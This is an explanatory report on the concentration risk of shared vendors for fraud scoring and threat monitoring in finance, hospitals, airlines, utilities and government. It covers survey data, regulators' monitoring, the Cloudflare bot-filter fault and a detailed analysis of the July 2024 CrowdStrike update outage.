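# Shared AI vendors for fraud detection and threat monitoring in critical sectors

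## What fraud scoring and threat monitoring do, and what a shared vendor changes

Banks, hospitals, airlines, utilities and public agencies all have to pick out a few hostile acts from a very large number of ordinary ones. They rely on two kinds of software for much of this. Fraud scoring rates how likely each transaction, account or claim is to be fraudulent, and the organisation acts on that score. Threat monitoring watches computers, networks or premises for signs of attack, and raises alerts or blocks activity. Both make two kinds of error: misses, where an attack or fraud gets through, and false alarms, where the software flags or blocks legitimate activity.

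Many organisations buy fraud scoring and threat monitoring instead of building them. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, noted in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that financial firms have long used vendors' models to spot fraud and unusual computer activity. A shared vendor supplies the same security function to many organisations in a sector. Its customers gain a specialist, but a single fault in the vendor's system can make many of them fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. The damage depends on which part of the system has gone wrong.

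### One card payment

When a customer pays by card in a shop, the terminal first checks with the bank that issued the card whether the PIN is right, the card is active and the balance covers the purchase. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes blocking rules as the next step. Human investigators write these if-then statements, for instance to refuse any internet purchase from an unsecured website. Neither step uses machine learning.

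The score comes from a model trained on past payments labelled genuine or fraudulent. Visa scores every transaction on its network while the payment is being processed and sends the score to the issuing bank. According to its product page, *Risk Essentials*, Visa evaluates more than 500 attributes per transaction in about a millisecond, using up to two years of account history. The Handbook instead describes a model that runs just after authorisation, when a high score can still block the card against further fraud but comes too late to stop the first purchase.

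A fraud score has no effect until the bank sets a threshold and sends payments that score above it to an automatic block or a human analyst. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes such a system at a European retail bank. It handles about 4.2 million card payments a day, within a limit of 200 milliseconds each, and about 0.08% of them are fraudulent. At the chosen threshold, the model catches 83% of frauds, and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. If those test results held in daily use, the bank would face roughly 3,360 frauds a day, catch about 2,790, miss about 570, and flag about 1,140 honest payments. With the same model, lowering the threshold to catch more fraud would also flag more honest payments.

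Investigators then review the flagged payments, phone cardholders and record what they learn, and the bank or vendor uses those findings to write new rules and retrain the model. Real alert systems also send analysts a random sample of payments whatever their score, according to *FAA Framework* (2025). This sample can reveal frauds that the model scored as safe. In the same paper, using large language models to investigate 1,500 alerts where the detector was unsure raised the detector's F1 score by 8.7 to 8.8% on two datasets of around half a million transactions. The F1 score combines the share of frauds caught with the share of flags that are right.

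A bank can decide for itself how to act on a vendor's fraud scores, or it can buy that decision too. Visa sells a tool that uses machine learning to recommend fraud rules, based on fraud at the client and its peers. In Visa's top service tier, a consultant takes over the bank's risk strategy entirely. Banks that buy all of this outsource the decisions that would otherwise have differed between them.

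### One event on one computer

Suppose a hospital clerk opens an email attachment containing a program that nobody there has seen before. The clerk's computer has an endpoint sensor, security software that monitors activity on the machine and can block it. According to IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?*, such sensors continuously collect data on running processes, network connections and file transfers, and send it to a central store, typically in the cloud.

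Machine learning and fixed rules both run at each end of that connection. According to Microsoft's documentation of Defender Antivirus, small models on the computer classify files within milliseconds, while a separate engine monitors how programs behave and blocks certain sequences of actions under predetermined rules. If a file is unfamiliar, the sensor sends a description of it, or the whole file, to Microsoft's cloud, where larger models, including neural networks that examine the file's full contents, return a result within seconds. The cloud also runs rules written by experts.

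CrowdStrike, another large supplier of endpoint sensors, ships its machine-learning models inside each new version of the sensor. Between versions, it sends out rapid updates that specify which patterns of behaviour the sensor should look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes these as heuristics "separate and distinct" from the AI on the sensor. In such a product, the part that changes fastest may contain no machine learning, so a reported failure of an "AI security tool" may not be a failure of its AI.

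If the attachment looks malicious, an alert goes to the hospital's security team. Large organisations often gather alerts and activity logs in one platform that applies further rules and filters. Some add a second platform that responds automatically, for example by disconnecting a suspect computer from the network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance for executives on both kinds of platform, warns that poor tuning can overwhelm staff with false alerts or leave real incidents without an alert. An automatic response triggered by normal activity may disrupt the service.

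The outcome still depends a good deal on how people respond to alerts. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent teams of simulated attackers against two unnamed organisations. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that three employees at a water utility clicked malicious links, each click set off a medium-severity alert, and staff isolated the three machines after about ten, two and twenty minutes. At a government services body, the endpoint tools also raised alerts, but defenders did not respond effectively. They were receiving thousands of false alarms, many ranked as more severe than the alerts from the actual intrusion, according to Security Affairs' *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*. The detection software worked in both places, so a better vendor would not obviously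 have protected the second organisation.

### The layers under the product

Two organisations with different vendors can still depend on the same company. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply chain of generative AI into chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications that users see. It calls a supplier further down the chain, which the customer needs but has no contract with, an nth-party provider.

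A security product may run on a model that belongs to another company. Infinant's *Transaction Processing*, the documentation for a banking platform, describes card payments that receive Visa's score and can then pass through third-party risk engines. A bank on that platform shares a model with a bank that buys directly from Visa. The Board's 2024 report found that financial firms are also increasingly exposed to cloud companies indirectly, through specialised AI vendors. Switching vendors may therefore leave a firm dependent on the same cloud company.

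Training data is the hardest layer to see. Microsoft describes its cloud models as drawing on signals from "a vast network of sensors", and those signals are a large part of what customers pay for. Anything the network has never recorded, or has recorded wrongly, therefore affects every customer's protection. Two competing vendors that learned from similar data could have the same gaps, with no contract between them to reveal the overlap.

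The Board's scheme describes generative AI and only partly fits older tools. A conventional fraud model like the one the European bank used does not need a pre-trained language model, and the Board finds that dependence and concentration have so far been more common in generative AI than in other machine learning. But the Board's three criteria also apply well to older tools. Criticality is how badly a failure would hurt the customer, concentration is how much of a sector's use goes to a few vendors, and substitutability is how quickly and fully a customer could replace a vendor. The Board found little evidence that authorities examine substitutability in any depth.

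Systems without AI can also have hidden dependencies. *The Microsoft Outage Left 15 Hotel Guests Poisoned by Chlorine* (Paganini, 2026) describes a German hotel whose chlorine alarm relied on Microsoft 365 to send alerts by email. An outage in November 2026 stopped the alert, and 15 guests were poisoned.

### Five forms of shared failure

A shared vendor can fail its customers in five ways:

1. Outage: the service stops, or customers cannot reach it.
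2. Bad update: the vendor sends out a faulty change and customers' systems take it in.
3. Common blind spot: the service runs normally, but the same kind of attack or fraud gets past it at every customer.
4. Breach of the vendor: an attacker breaks into the vendor and through it reaches customers' data or systems.
5. Withdrawal of the service: the vendor, one of its own suppliers or a government ends or restricts access.

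These failures can overlap, since a bad update often causes an outage, but some are noticed much sooner than others. Customers usually notice an outage within minutes, whereas a blind spot produces no error message and may last until somebody adds up the losses.

When its check is not working, a system fails open if it lets activity pass unchecked and fails closed if it halts activity. Defender fails open by design. By default, it holds a suspicious file for up to ten seconds while it waits for a verdict from the cloud, then lets the file run if none has arrived. Administrators can extend the wait by up to fifty seconds. Failing open is probably the right choice for a hospital, because a lost internet connection should not stop staff from opening files. But an attacker who delays the verdict long enough can get a suspicious file to run without one.

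In an accident at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, one fault caused different failures at different customers. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score every request for signs that a bot sent it, and site owners write rules that act on the score. The model reads a file listing the traits to consider, and Cloudflare refreshes that file across its whole network every few minutes to keep up with new bots. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day that the software had room for 200 traits, normally used about 60, and crashed when the oversized file arrived. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later.

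Customers on Cloudflare's newer system got error pages, so for them the filter failed closed. On the older system, traffic kept moving, but every request received a score of zero. Sites that used the score to block bots turned away large numbers of genuine visitors, while sites that did not use it in their rules were unaffected. The older system failed neither open nor closed, because it kept returning scores that were wrong. The incident was mostly not an AI failure, since the fault was in an ordinary database query and the model had made no bad prediction. But Cloudflare pushed the file everywhere so quickly to keep a machine-learning filter current, so the AI played some part in how far the fault spread.

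### A hundred banks and one new fraud

Sharing a vendor can make banks' failures happen together without making them more common on average. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 2% chance of missing a new fraud pattern. The expected number of banks that miss it is 100 × 0.02 = 2, whether they use a hundred vendors or one, because the expected total is the sum of the banks' individual chances, however closely their errors are linked.

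The spread around the average behaves differently. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. One bank's result then has variance p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a miss, and n independent banks together have variance np(1 − p). If their errors are linked, each pair of banks adds a further term in proportion to r, the correlation between their errors, and the total becomes

variance = np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

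With n = 100 and p = 0.02, the first part is 1.96. The second part is 1 when the errors are independent, 30.7 when r = 0.3, and 100 when all the banks err together. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the product of the two parts.

| Correlation between banks' errors (r) | Expected misses | Standard deviation | Chance that ten or more banks miss |
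|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2 | 1.4 | about 1 in 29,000 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 7.8 | about 1 in 170 |
| 1 (all err together) | 2 | 14 | 1 in 50 |

The middle row's figure in the last column requires one more assumption, because a correlation alone does not determine the whole distribution. The assumption is that every bank's result depends on one shared component for 30% of new fraud patterns, and that the banks err independently for the rest. The 0.3 is only an illustration. Real values would depend on how many of the layers the banks share and how much each bank's own rules differ.

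Shared errors leave the average number of misses unchanged but make the bad case far worse. With independent errors, typically about two banks miss a new fraud and the other 98 can warn them. With fully shared errors, every bank catches 49 in 50 new fraud patterns and every bank misses the remaining one, so no bank in the group can raise the alarm. The same arithmetic applies to outages if p is the chance that a bank's service is down, and r can come close to 1 for customers who all rely on the same running service.

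All this holds p fixed, but a good shared vendor may well lower it, partly because it can learn from fraud at many banks at once. The Financial Stability Board's 2024 report acknowledges that relying on a given provider can in some cases improve risk management and overall resilience. If the vendor halved the miss rate to 1%, the expected number of misses would fall from 2 to 1, but the standard deviation with fully shared errors would still be about 10. To match the standard deviation of 1.4 for a hundred independent banks, the vendor would have to cut the miss rate a hundredfold, to about 0.02%.

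## Which sectors use the same vendors

How far a vendor's fault spreads depends on how many organisations in a sector use that vendor, and for most sectors nobody seems to have published that number. Surveys usually measure instead whether a firm uses any AI, uses a general model such as OpenAI's, or buys AI from outside. A bank can do all three and still run its own fraud scoring. A survey about general models would also count a bank as independent if it bought every fraud score from a vendor whose software contains no general model.

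Finance has the most figures, because its regulators and researchers regularly ask firms about AI.

### General models at financial firms

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, ran the widest survey for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, it surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other regulators. The firms included 203 fintechs (companies built around financial technology) and 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers.

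About 81% of the firms were adopting AI in some form. When the centre asked which companies' general models they used, allowing more than one answer, 76% named OpenAI, 57% Google and 35% Anthropic. OpenAI's share was 85% among fintechs but 64% among traditional institutions. The lower figure is the better guide to banks, though it may still be too high. The centre recruited volunteers through partner organisations and LinkedIn, and firms keen on AI were probably more willing to answer. More than a third of the firms had 50 employees or fewer, and only 19 had more than 50,000.

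A firm that uses OpenAI's models does not necessarily use them for security. The most common uses of AI among these firms, counting pilots, were process automation (79%), data visualisation and software engineering (75% each) and customer support (74%), compared with 57% for fraud detection. That 57% includes firms that built their own fraud models and firms that bought them, and covers both general and conventional models. If OpenAI's service stopped, about three-quarters of these firms would be affected, but probably in their office work and customer chat before their fraud checks.

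Specialist vendors may supply more of the fraud detection that firms buy than the makers of general-purpose models. Among vendors with products made for finance, 47% said they offered event detection, the category that includes spotting fraud, compared with 26% of general-purpose AI vendors. This evidence is weak because the centre counted vendors, not their customers, and a specialist can build its own product on OpenAI's model.

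Dependence on shared vendors is heavier in cloud computing, which the AI models run on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together serve more than 80% of the firms, and Amazon alone serves 46%. The cloud and the model often come from the same company. Of the firms that rent Google's cloud, 88% also use Google's models. The figure for Microsoft is only 35%, but it covers just Microsoft's own Phi models. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, so the true overlap is probably larger.

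### Outside suppliers at UK firms

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets, have surveyed firms about AI about every two years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that a third of all AI use cases came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. The survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The Financial Stability Board, reviewing the same survey, noted that firms rated only about 16% of their third-party use cases as highly material, meaning highly important to the business.

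The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared in October 2026. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that the share of firms using AI had risen from 75% to 86%. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reported that third-party AI was present in 53% of high-materiality systems.

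The outsourcing figures from the two surveys, 33% and then 53% two years later, are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all AI use cases and the second is a share of only the most important systems. Outsourcing may well have grown, but the difference between the figures does not show by how much. The 53% matters more for shared failure, since a fault in a system that a firm considers vital does more harm than a fault in a meeting summariser. However, it covers every kind of system, from credit decisions to trading, and not just fraud scoring and threat monitoring.

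In 2024, the three most-named suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers (up from 18% in 2022) and 33% of the data providers. By 2026, three suppliers held 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage. These are shares of the relationships that firms listed, so 79% does not mean that 79% of firms depend on the three. A bank that runs its fraud system on Amazon's cloud and a staff chatbot on a small supplier's would add one relationship to the top three's total and one to the other suppliers', even though only the loss of the first could stop its payments.

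In the same summary, only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of the third-party systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the vendor. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. Because they were describing themselves, the real level of understanding could be lower. In the Cambridge survey, just over half of vendors rated their financial clients as having little or no expertise with tools that explain a model's decisions. A bank without this expertise can see that a fraud score has changed but would struggle to establish whether the vendor's model is at fault.

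### What regulators track

Regulators could add up dependence across firms, which no single bank can do, but few do. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 24% of authorities collected data on AI adoption by the firms they oversee. Only 18% collected data on firms' dependence on third-party AI, and 45% had no plan to start within two years. Even fewer collected data on AI-related cyber risks (13%) or fraud committed with AI (9%).

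In the Financial Stability Board's early 2025 survey, a large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption. Differences between the samples probably explain most of the gap with the Cambridge survey. The Board heard from 28 authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and its members oversee the world's largest financial systems. In the Cambridge survey, 61% of the authorities came from emerging and developing economies, where regulators have less money and fewer specialists. Monitoring is therefore probably better where most of the world's banking happens than the 24% suggests. Even so, fewer than half of the Board's respondents collected the data every year, none did so more often, and only a few tried to assess how critical the AI services were.

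In October 2025 the Board proposed indicators that authorities could use to do better, grouped under criticality, concentration and substitutability:

| Criterion | What an authority could collect | Applied to a vendor of fraud scores |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; banks' own maps of what their critical operations depend on | Can the bank still approve payments if the scores stop? |
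| Concentration | Number of critical AI services that rest on one provider, or on closely connected ones | How many banks use this vendor, directly or through another product? |
| Substitutability | Cost and time needed to switch; number of competing providers | How many months would a bank need to move to another vendor? |

The right-hand column is illustrative, and no authority appears to have published such answers for a named fraud or security vendor. To gauge systemic weight, the Board adds the number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on third-party AI, along with their share of the sector's assets.

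Some of this would be hard to collect consistently. When banks adapt a model they bought, some report it as third-party and others as internally developed, so a survey could classify the same vendor's fraud model differently at two banks. Authorities also rarely question vendors directly. To measure substitutability, the Board suggests public leaderboards that compare the price and performance of language models. These may help a bank choose between chatbots, but they don't measure a fraud vendor's records of past fraud or its connections to the bank's payment systems, which are part of the vendor's value.

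Smaller institutions may depend the most on AI vendors and be the least visible to regulators. The Board cites surveys by FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, that found many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside providers for their AI. A regulator that concentrates on the largest banks could therefore miss a vendor with hundreds of small customers, even though none of those customers is important on its own.

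In the UK, the main forum for this problem is the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which the Bank of England and the FCA launched in May 2025 to bring regulators and industry together. Its work includes addressing concentration risk from third-party model providers, according to Financial Institutions News. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes the Consortium's plan to publish a report later in 2026 covering this risk, unexplained decisions, market contagion and AI agents. The Bank also told three government departments in April 2026 that it would work with other countries on concentration risk, according to RegAlert's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026).

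The Consortium can advise but does not make rules. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) state that members' views do not represent those of their employers or the regulators, and should not be taken as a sign of future policy. The Consortium focuses on companies that provide models, so a vendor of conventional fraud scoring could have as many UK customers as a model company and receive less of its attention.

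### Incidents that began at a third party

Incident reports also reveal dependence by showing where failures start. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required EU financial firms to report major technology incidents, meaning those that seriously harm the systems behind a firm's critical or important functions. The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), by the three European Supervisory Authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, reviews the first year of these reports.

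Firms covered by DORA reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm. A third party's failure caused 29% of them, or about 980. The authorities count technology suppliers, other financial firms and infrastructure providers as third parties, so this category can include both a cloud outage and a failure at a central payment system.

One fault can also appear many times in the total, because each affected firm reports a major incident separately. The authorities give the example of small banks in one group that share infrastructure and large suppliers, where a single failure can generate dozens of reports. Suppose one supplier's outage affects 20 banks, and 49 other banks each have a fault of their own. Third parties would account for 20 of the 69 reports, or 29%, but only one of the 50 underlying faults. The 29% is therefore a reasonable measure of how often other organisations'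 failures affect firms, but not of how often suppliers fail.

Two events that produced visible peaks in the reports did not involve AI or security software. On 27 February 2025, the euro area's T2 payment system was down for about ten hours after a storage component failed in a way not seen before in similar systems. On 28 April, a blackout hit Spain and Portugal. The main banks' data centres kept running on backup generators, but card terminals lost power or connection and many customers could not get online. In both cases, firms depended on a service with no ready substitute, and a second fraud-scoring vendor would not have helped.

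Cybersecurity incidents made up 10% of the total. The authorities suggest that the share is low because existing safeguards are working. That may be right, but firms can report only the attacks they notice, so a blind spot common to many firms' threat monitoring would also keep the share low.

Most incidents did limited damage. Nearly 60% affected fewer than a thousand clients, and only 30 incidents disrupted more than a million transactions. The authorities left out about 15% of the major incidents that firms notified because these had no final report by the cut-off in February 2026, and another 15% or so of reports had a blank cost field. The review does not list incidents by supplier or by the function that failed. The authorities plan to link incident reports to the registers of technology contracts that DORA requires firms to keep, which would make it easier to trace failures to particular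 suppliers.

The financial figures overlap with the question of shared security vendors at different points, and none of them covers it fully:

| Figure | Any AI | General model | Outside supplier | Security function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% of UK firms use AI (Jakubowski) | Yes | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
| 76% of firms use OpenAI's models (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not separated |
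| 57% of firms use or pilot AI for fraud detection (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance) | Yes | Not separated | Not separated | Yes |
| 53% of UK high-materiality AI systems involve third parties (Wraight) | Yes | Not separated | Yes | Not separated |
| 29% of major EU incidents began at a third party (European Supervisory Authorities) | Not separated | Not separated | Yes | Not separated |

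Counting banks by fraud-scoring vendor would require a survey with a "yes" in both of the last two columns. The card networks are the obvious shared vendors for card payments, but that conclusion comes from how the networks operate, not from any of these surveys.

### Endpoint sensors in hospitals, airlines and government

Outside finance, there seems to be no comparable public survey of who buys threat monitoring from whom. The main suppliers of endpoint sensors to large organisations include Microsoft, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro and Sophos. Microsoft has an advantage because Defender Antivirus comes with Windows and runs unless the organisation installs something else.

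Market research firms estimate these companies' market shares, but usually from revenue across all industries. A vendor with 20% of worldwide sales could protect half of a country's hospitals or hardly any. Security revenue is also hard to isolate, because Microsoft includes its more advanced sensor in some of its broader business licences and analysts have to decide how much of the licence fee to assign to security. A better measure of exposure to common-cause failure would be the share of hospitals, or preferably of hospital beds, protected by each vendor's sensor. For airlines, it would be the share of flights. No such figures seem to exist for either sector.

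The best evidence that these sectors share a vendor is the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which stopped computers at hospitals, airlines and public agencies on the same day. All three clearly had large CrowdStrike customers. But the outage revealed only one vendor's customers. Organisations that stayed online might have used a different sensor or had CrowdStrike on computers that did not receive the update.

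The US federal government probably knows the most about its own use of shared vendors. A May 2021 executive order required civilian agencies to adopt endpoint sensors. An October 2021 memorandum from the White House budget office required agencies to work with CISA and give it access to their deployments. CISA also helps agencies buy the products, and CrowdStrike announced in December 2021 that its platform was one of those CISA had chosen to support.

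CISA is well placed to know how many agencies depend on each vendor, though it does not appear to publish the numbers. There is a reasonable argument for keeping agency-level details private, since an attacker who knew which product each agency uses would know which one to defeat. That argument is weaker for totals, because a figure such as "Vendor A protects 40% of agencies' computers" would help Congress judge the risk of a shared failure without identifying any agency.

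Security vendors are also harder to count in hospitals, because many infusion pumps, scanners and other medical devices cannot run an endpoint sensor. Companies such as Claroty and Armis monitor these devices from the network instead. A hospital can have one vendor for its office computers and another for its medical equipment, and a survey question about "your security vendor" would miss one of them.

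### Monitoring inside electricity networks

A new rule will soon require one kind of threat monitoring on the US electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Earlier cybersecurity standards concentrated on the edge of a utility's control network, where firewalls separate it from the outside. An intruder who got past that edge could move between machines inside with much less chance of detection. FERC was worried about attackers who get in through a trusted supplier, as in the 2020 SolarWinds attack, when intruders hid malicious code in the software company's updates.

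The new standard, CIP-015-1, which FERC approved in June 2025, requires monitoring inside the edge. A utility has to:

1. collect data on connections, devices and communications within its network, at points it selects by assessing the risk;
2. detect anomalous activity in that data;
3. evaluate the anomalies to decide whether to act.

It must also keep data related to anomalies and protect that data from deletion or tampering. The standard covers the grid's high-impact systems and the medium-impact systems that can communicate with outside networks, but not low-impact systems, which are the most numerous. Control centres have until 2028 to comply, and the other medium-impact sites have until 2030.

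CIP-015-1 does not require AI or an outside vendor, and a utility with enough skilled staff could meet it with open-source tools and its own rules. Many utilities will probably buy a product, though, and fairly few vendors specialize in industrial control systems. Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Claroty do, and Microsoft and Cisco sell competing products. Since every utility faces the same deadlines, many will be buying from this group within a few years of each other. FERC wanted the rule partly because of a compromised supplier, but the rule could make more utilities dependent on the same few suppliers.

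The number of utilities using each vendor is not publicly known. Compliance auditors will see which product each utility has chosen, but the standard does not require anyone to add up the choices. In July 2021 the White House reported that more than 150 electricity utilities, with almost 90 million residential customers, had installed or agreed to install technology to monitor their control systems, but it did not name the vendors.

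The other figure is for the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, a shared service that is not a commercial vendor. Utilities in the program place sensors at the edge of their networks and send the data to a common centre, where analysts at a US national laboratory compare it with government intelligence. The Department of Energy has estimated that participants serve roughly three-quarters of US electricity customers. That is probably the best public measure of shared threat monitoring in any of these sectors. As with a shared commercial vendor, participants gain pooled knowledge but risk common blind spots.

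Network monitoring also fails differently from an endpoint sensor, which can stop the computer it runs on. Products for control networks usually analyse a copy of the traffic, so if one crashes, electricity keeps flowing and the utility loses only its monitoring. This is much better for a grid operator, but the failure is easier to overlook. In electricity, the more likely shared failures are that customers all miss the same threat or that someone breaches the vendor, whose product holds a detailed map of each customer's control network.

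Some of these vendors also sell to more than one sector. Claroty, which monitors medical devices in hospitals, sells to utilities too, and Microsoft supplies security software to banks, hospitals, airlines, utilities and public agencies. A bank regulator that counted every bank using Microsoft's sensor would still not know how many nearby hospitals and power companies would fail at the same time as those banks.

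## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small update to its endpoint sensor, and Windows computers in hospitals, airports, banks and government offices crashed soon after receiving it. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, so that small share included computers used by airline check-in staff, hospitals and emergency services. Airlines worldwide cancelled 5,078 flights that day, 4.6% of the schedule, although an unrelated outage in Microsoft's cloud also disrupted them. No attacker was involved, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

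### A rule that needed a twenty-first value

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the sensor for five months. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which added monitoring of named pipes, channels that Windows programs use to pass data to one another and that attackers sometimes abuse. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote detection rules for named pipes and sent them out in Channel File 291. Each rule compares details of an event on the computer with a set of patterns. The template for these rules listed 21 details to examine, but the code that collected the details supplied only 20.

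The mismatch got through every check:

1. CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases on the new template. Every rule in them had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look at the missing value.
2. The first real rules went out on 5 March, after a stress test, and three more updates followed in April. These also had wildcards in the 21st field, and they worked.
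3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules. One of them required a particular value in the 21st field.
4. A program called the Content Validator checked the new rules before release. It took the template's word that there would be 21 values, and passed them.
5. On each customer's computer, the next named-pipe event made the sensor look up the 21st item in a list of 20.

The list held memory addresses, each pointing to one piece of text. The sensor treated unrelated data just past the end of the list as a twenty-first address and tried to read from it, but the address did not point to valid memory.

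Programmers usually prevent this with a bounds check, which compares the requested position with the length of the list, but the sensor had none at this point in its code. Cloudflare's oversized file crashed its bot filter for a similar reason sixteen months later. In both cases the software checked its own company's files less strictly than it would probably have checked files from outside.

### Why the whole computer went down

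CrowdStrike's sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and hardware for every other program. If code in the kernel tries to read invalid memory, Windows stops the whole machine and shows a blue error screen, because the faulty code may already have damaged data that other programs rely on. When an ordinary program makes the same error, Windows closes only that program.

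Restarting an affected computer often did not fix it. CrowdStrike loads its kernel driver early in the start-up process to catch malicious software that also tries to start early. The computer could therefore load the driver, read the faulty rules and crash again before anyone could repair it.

A security product in the kernel can see every program that starts and every file that changes, and can block a malicious program before it runs. A sensor outside the kernel has relied on the information Windows made available, and an intruder who gained control of the machine could switch it off more easily.

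CrowdStrike puts each new version of its sensor through Microsoft's certification programme, which tests kernel drivers, using the latest rule files available at the time. The rules that CrowdStrike sends out between versions count as configuration data rather than code, so they do not need a new certificate. On 19 July, a rule file that had not been part of the certification tests crashed the certified driver.

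### Everyone received it at once

In a staged rollout, a vendor sends an update to a small group of computers, watches for trouble, and then releases it to larger groups. CrowdStrike's customers already had some similar protection for new versions of the sensor itself, because they could choose to stay a version or two behind. That choice did not apply to the rule files, so a hospital on an older version received the July file at the same time as everyone else, provided that version was 7.11 or later.

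CrowdStrike's preliminary review attributed the release to trust in the earlier tests, the validator and the four previous successful updates. None of these had tested a specific value in the 21st field, so the earlier updates showed only that the template worked with a wildcard there.

Nobody outside CrowdStrike was in a good position to catch the fault. Customers could not delay the rule files or test them on a spare computer first. Microsoft had certified the driver without the new file. Independent product tests measure whether a sensor detects attacks and provide little information about how its vendor releases updates. The EU and UK lists of directly supervised suppliers came later and include no specialist security vendor.

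### The part AI played

AI seems to have played no direct part in the crash. CrowdStrike describes the faulty content as behavioural rules, separate from the machine-learning models on the sensor. The company has an interest in protecting the reputation of its AI, but the technical evidence supports this account. The rules consisted of text patterns written by engineers, and the crash record shows the driver failing as it fetched text to compare with one of them. Microsoft's analysis also pointed to CrowdStrike's driver.

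The models reached customers more safely than the hand-written rules did, because they shipped in new versions of the sensor, which go through certification and which customers could already hold back. The rules were delivered faster and with fewer safeguards.

The case is still good evidence about AI vendors, because they also have to deliver updates. If a vendor sent out a new model as quickly and widely as CrowdStrike sent its update, with the same access to the kernel, a badly formed model file could crash customers' machines. Even a valid model could do damage by classifying a normal part of Windows as malicious and blocking it everywhere.

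The outage does not show how often customers of one AI vendor all miss the same attack. The fault did not cause CrowdStrike's models to miss any attacks on 19 July, at least while the computers were running. The two problems also need different remedies. CrowdStrike lists crashes, surges in false alarms and slow performance as the problems that a staged rollout should reveal. A model that misses a new attack causes none of these, so it could pass through every stage unnoticed.

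### Recovery took hours in some places and days in others

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet downloaded it. A crashed computer could recover if it restarted with a network connection and downloaded the corrected file before crashing again, though some needed several attempts. If that failed, somebody had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. Many organisations encrypt their disks, so staff also had to type a 48-digit recovery key for each computer. A few organisations had stored those keys on servers that had crashed too.

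In *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025) describe the night of the update at ECU Health, the group of nine North Carolina hospitals where they work. ECU recorded 8,647 crashes, equivalent to about 60% of its roughly 14,500 devices. Most devices that crashed recovered with a reboot, but 729 needed hands-on repair.

The first reports of crashes at ECU came in at 1:30 am local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike withdrew the file, and reached the technical staff at 1:38 am. The executive on call was told at 3:40 am, and the main command centre opened at 5:30 am. Faster escalation would have led to earlier repairs, but it could not have prevented any of the crashes. By morning, ECU staff were going from ward to ward putting sticky notes on broken computers so that people would not report them twice.

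ECU's electronic health record stayed available throughout, although staff could not reach it from a crashed computer. Dennis and colleagues attribute this partly to the time of the update. Few people were logged in at midnight, so some of the servers that deliver the record were not in use and did not crash. Nurses could also give medication using mobile phones that the hospitals had introduced a few months earlier. The update might have caused much more disruption at midday, and it did arrive during working hours in Asia and Australia. ECU's staff conclude that operations continued with minimal disruption, but they are judging their own response and do not report what happened to patients.

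Across all customers, CrowdStrike counted about 97% as many Windows sensors online on 25 July as before the update, and about 99% as many on 29 July. The count normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so by 29 July it was close to its usual level. The share of crashed computers that had recovered must have been lower than these percentages, which include computers that never crashed.

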